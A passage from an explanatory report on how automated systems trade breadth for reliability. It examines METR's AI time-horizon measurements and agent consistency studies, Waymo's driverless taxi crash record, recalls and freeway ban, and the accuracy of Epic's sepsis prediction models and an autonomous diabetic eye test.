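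The logistic curve also fits poorly on very short tasks. It predicts almost perfect success, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. A few such failures make the fitted curve flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only added successes.

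METR also fitted other reasonable curves to the same data. For Opus 4.6, the horizon estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 at a 50% success rate and about two at 80%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit uses the same slope for all models. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes, which implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes instead of 19 seconds. Because curves with the same slope never cross, this version partly assumes that a model with a longer horizon at one success rate has a longer horizon at every other.

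None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this length for Opus 4.6. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

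The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its experts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, finds a similar doubling time of 4.3 months, though its title also calls the 80% horizons "an order of magnitude off". The growth in horizons is therefore much better established than the length of any single horizon.

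### Does length measure breadth or difficulty?

METR describes the time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. A long task is one like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. This differs from the case of the program that had to read 100 X-rays without an error, where breadth was the number of cases.

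A long task might still resemble that program if it consisted of many equally risky steps. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. The measured ratios are lower: 22% for o3, 18% for GPT-5 and 10% for Opus 4.6. One explanation is that tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A user who could recognise in advance the tasks it always completes would get high reliability without choosing shorter tasks, much as a good confidence signal helps a chatbot decide when to abstain.

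The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaces METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly harder for an AI system than a two-minute one. Extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

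Task length doesn't capture most of an agent's breadth, if breadth means the variety of work it can do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the time-horizon measure beyond the original software and research tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Success rates also vary by type of work within one company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

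Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an update to METR's tests that covers a wider range of work, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

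Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons are also far shorter in real work than on benchmarks. Naam compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026 with estimates from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The ratios Naam gives imply real-world horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which is extrapolated from another index of AI capability. But METR's figure of 70 minutes for the older Opus 4.6 is still about six times the OpenAI figure.

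The comparison depends on which tasks count as fair. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.

Within a single field, task length can stand for breadth. There are more tasks of up to an hour than of up to a minute, so an agent with a longer horizon can take on more of the field's work. But an agent with a 12-hour horizon in software may still be narrower than one that can handle only five-minute tasks in software, law, medicine and accounting.

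### Repeating the same task

A success rate averaged over tasks also doesn't show whether an agent will succeed again on a task it has already completed. Rabanser and colleagues tested this in a study first published in February 2026 and later extended to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which agents deal with simulated airline customers. They excluded 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

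Each agent tried each task five times under identical conditions. For a task with a success rate of *p*, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds three times out of five on every task. Both have a 60% success rate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.04.

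Inconsistency is not always a drawback. If the second agent's attempts are independent and a reliable program can check its work, it has a 99% chance of completing any task within five attempts, while the first agent will never complete 40 of the tasks. Without a checker, the second agent's user has only an 8% chance of seeing five successes in a row.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured how much the agents' sequence of actions and resource use varied between runs. For robustness, they reworded each instruction five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail 20% of the time. For predictability, they asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task and used a Brier score calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

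Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved much less than accuracy. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. They were also uneven:

- Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered formats, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions.
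- Calibration improved noticeably, while the ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it worsened for some of the newest models.

The measures are only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe them as independent. An agent with an average success rate of 95% must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81. The Brier score also tends to rise with accuracy. An agent scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and always reports 50% confidence, and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. For agents that already succeed more than half the time, both effects should raise reliability as accuracy improves, so the small gains are more surprising.

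The evidence is still limited because Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, which cover little of what agents do, and only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each set. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of task length itself. On GAIA's harder tasks, calibration and discrimination were modestly worse, but robustness did not vary systematically with difficulty.

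Later results partly support the view that high benchmark scores do not guarantee dependable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the group's standard for its employees. The test did not measure consistency between runs. METR, however, found that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, which suggests that the length of task agents can do fairly reliably has grown about as fast as the length they can do half the time. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can reach 80% on longer tasks by always succeeding on four-fifths of them or by failing each one a fifth of the time.

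## Driverless taxis and clinical prediction in use

Companies often introduce driverless taxis and medical software under limited conditions and expand their use later. Accident and patient records can then show whether errors became more common as the conditions widened. Certainty here is measured by an average-case error rate, such as crashes per million miles. Breadth is the range of places and circumstances in which people use the system.

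### The operational design domain

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its maker intends it to work. On the standard scale of automation, a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving without supervision within its domain. Level 5, the highest level, would require it to do so under all conditions. No Level 5 vehicle exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. The taxis run by Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, are Level 4.

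California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may operate in the state. A manufacturer must state its cars' intended operating domain in its application. Draft DMV rules would also require the manufacturer to certify that its cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside that domain. A car that stops driving itself at the edge of its permitted area is abstaining, and it only has to compare its position with a map to do so. Detecting unusual conditions on a familiar road is much harder.

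The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists the steps by which the permitted area has grown. The commission, which licenses passenger services, approved paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County in August 2023. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024 and San José in March 2025. In November 2025, the DMV approved a far larger area, which CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* describes as the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California.

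### Waymo's crash record

IIHS compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The 68% figure comes from only 64 Waymo crashes. If the crashes were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 75%. The figure also depends on judgement, because companies have had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS researchers therefore kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported, about 22% of the total for all companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar rule and kept 27%, including doubtful cases. If that looser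 standard raised Waymo's count in the same proportion, the 68% reduction would fall to about 60%.

Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in reported crashes had no passengers. In a comparison of similar crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars, 44% of those involving driverless cars with passengers, and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless cars and human drivers, so the 81% reduction in injury crashes probably overstates how much better the cars drive.

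Critics also object to comparing driverless taxis with the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted and may have an old car. A Streetsblog USA (2026) headline calls the human safety bar "way too low". *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of insurance claims that takes car age into account. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers in general and 86% fewer than drivers of the newest cars with driver assistance. The study did not compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers alone.

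Waymo's driverless taxis also crashed less often than human drivers in other comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's more recent figures, reported by EVwire, cover 220 million miles up to March 2026 and show 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 45 crashes. That implies about three such crashes instead of 48, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82% to 99% for the reduction.

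Tests before launch can establish much less. The DMV's draft rules would require 100,000 test miles within the intended domain. IIHS's figures imply that human drivers have about four reportable crashes per million miles, so an average driver has a 67% chance of completing 100,000 miles without one.

### Did crash rates rise as service spread?

The table lists the four cities in the order Waymo began service there. The last column comes from Jang's study of insurance pricing and counts every crash that Waymo reported, including minor ones.

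| City | Service began | Reportable crash rate compared with human drivers, 2021–2024 | All reported crashes per million miles, June 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 76% lower | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 35% lower | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 71% lower | 7.2 |
| Austin | 2024 | 4% higher | 10.2 |

Driverless taxis' performance relative to human drivers does not decline steadily from older to newer cities, since they did much better in Los Angeles than in San Francisco. Austin's result comes from a small sample. Streetsblog USA adds that San Francisco's figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

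In the last column, crash rates rise from the oldest city to the newest, but some cities are more dangerous for everyone. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Jang also estimated each city's recent mileage from its share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to the end of 2025. A growing new service probably has a larger share of recent miles than of past ones, so Austin's true crash rate was probably below 10.2.

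Waymo's totals show no sign of safety getting worse up to March 2026. An earlier update reported 544 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. By March 2026 the figure was 707, still a reduction of 82%, so the reduction over the added miles must also have been about 82%. However, the cities with the most miles dominate the totals, and the earlier update left Atlanta out of its comparisons by city because the cars had driven too little there.

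The effect of weather is even less clear. Jang's model included the share of operating hours with rain or fog in each city, but four cities were too few to show whether rain raised or lowered the crash rate.

Jang also tried to predict crash rates in new cities from their similarity to existing ones, using features such as road layout and the number of pedestrians. For Miami, before any local driving, the 95% range was 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, too wide to be much use to an insurer. The bounds for shifted data would not solve this problem either, because they depend on assumptions about how the new city differs. In Jang's simulations, one round of testing needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of favouring the correct measure of similarity over a simpler one.

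### Closed lanes, school buses and dark traffic lights

A low average crash rate can hide situations that the cars handle badly. Some of these became apparent only after Waymo extended its service.

Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In June 2026, the company recalled more than 3,800 taxis because they might enter closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had already driven past signs marking a ramp as closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

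The problem returned in the autumn, when three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, and the company paused freeway rides in every other market. It was the second halt in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

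Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no reported collisions or injuries (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*), so it would not have appeared in crash statistics.

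The DMV's ban gives up breadth to gain certainty. It is crude because it also rules out the freeway driving that the cars handled well. A narrower rule, such as "avoid closed lanes", would give up less breadth, but it requires the car to recognise a closed lane, which it could not do. Even the verified braking controller that Floridi proposes would not help if the car failed to detect that it should brake.

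School buses are a similar case on ordinary streets. American drivers must stop when a bus displays its stop sign and flashing red lights, but Waymo's taxis sometimes drove past. The company issued a software fix and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is now investigating whether the recall worked.

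According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the fix was fully in place. The fix therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may have lowered the rate of incidents per school bus encountered. By spring 2026 Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week, and at that pace its cars have covered more miles since the fix than in all the years before it. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many school buses the cars met.

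In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and some Waymo taxis stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. So many cars asked at once that some had to wait, and the waiting cars blocked traffic. Asking for help is a way for a car to abstain, and it normally causes little disruption, but the power cut affected a large part of the fleet at the same time.

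San Diego's public transport operator cited the power cut when it opposed Waymo's expansion, arguing that stopped taxis could block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for its procedures during disruptions, but ruled that safe driving on public roads was a matter for the DMV. The commission approved Waymo's passenger safety plan in August 2026. An approved domain can also shrink during an emergency, because the DMV's 2026 rules let emergency officials order driverless fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

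### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and co-authors tested the model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), on data from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

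Epic's sepsis model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 whom doctors had not treated in time.

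Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how the prediction task was specified. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and ignored scores from after a doctor had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

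The first model's accuracy also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside tests in which this ranking score ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

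### The revised model in new hospitals

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each health system can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits in four health systems. For each system, they found the alert threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases included in the test. The last column, calculated from their figures, also includes the cases they left out because the model had no reliable score.

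| Health system | Ranking score | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The ranking scores are in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for the new version. But a score of 20 triggers an alert at Michigan and not at the other three, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many or too few alerts. Most alerts are still false, partly because sepsis is rare. MetroHealth has the best ranking score, but fewer than 2% of the visits in its test involved sepsis, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alerts than true ones.

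The model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit when the patient has no blood count yet. Some patients meet the criteria for sepsis within that hour. Ignoring the early scores is a form of abstention, and a 60% detection rate does not show how many cases this excludes.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Its ranking score was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the score was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

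A broader group of patients can make a model look more accurate. In the same study, 68% of visits ended in the emergency department without admission. The overall ranking score was 0.89 by the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Most people who go home the same day are easy to tell apart from sepsis patients, so including them raises the overall score. This may also explain part of the difference between the four health systems. Half the visits at Emory and MetroHealth lasted about five hours or less, while the typical visit was much longer at the other two.

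### An eye test that can decline

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a test for diabetic eye disease, under much tighter conditions. It examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether a patient should see a specialist. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it specified which camera to use.

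Michael Abràmoff and co-authors tested the system in a trial of 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. It detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 91% of those without it (its specificity). These rates apply only to patients with usable images, who were 96% of those for whom experts had made a diagnosis.

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, and the system declines 4% of each group. It finds about 84 of the 96 remaining cases and misses 12. It also refers about 80 healthy people, so roughly half its referrals are correct. The clinic can send the 40 declined patients, whose images were unusable, to a specialist, so declining them need not lead to missed cases. In the sepsis system, by contrast, a patient without a reliable score triggers no alert, and staff could wrongly assume that the patient is at low risk.

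### Telling the causes apart

Records from use can reveal errors that tests missed, such as those involving closed lanes and school buses. The cause of a change in the error rate is harder to establish, because several things usually change at once.

Wong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running both versions of the Epic model on the same patients. The first version's ranking scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better in every health system, so a change of patients cannot explain the improvement. But all four systems had adjusted the second version to their own patients, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the adjustment, or how the model would perform in a hospital that didn't adjust it.

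A system in use can also change the data that researchers use to judge it. The usual clinical definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so cause the patient to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues ruled out this effect by hiding the scores from doctors. But the ranking score still fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common check for sepsis. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore have come from signs that doctors were already concerned.

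Waymo's expansion is harder to analyse in this way. The November 2025 permit added parts of California and a new vehicle, the Ojai, at the same time, and the company keeps updating its software. If the crash rate is higher in San Diego than in San Francisco, the cause could be the city, the vehicle or the software. Running both kinds of vehicle with the same software in both cities would help separate these effects.
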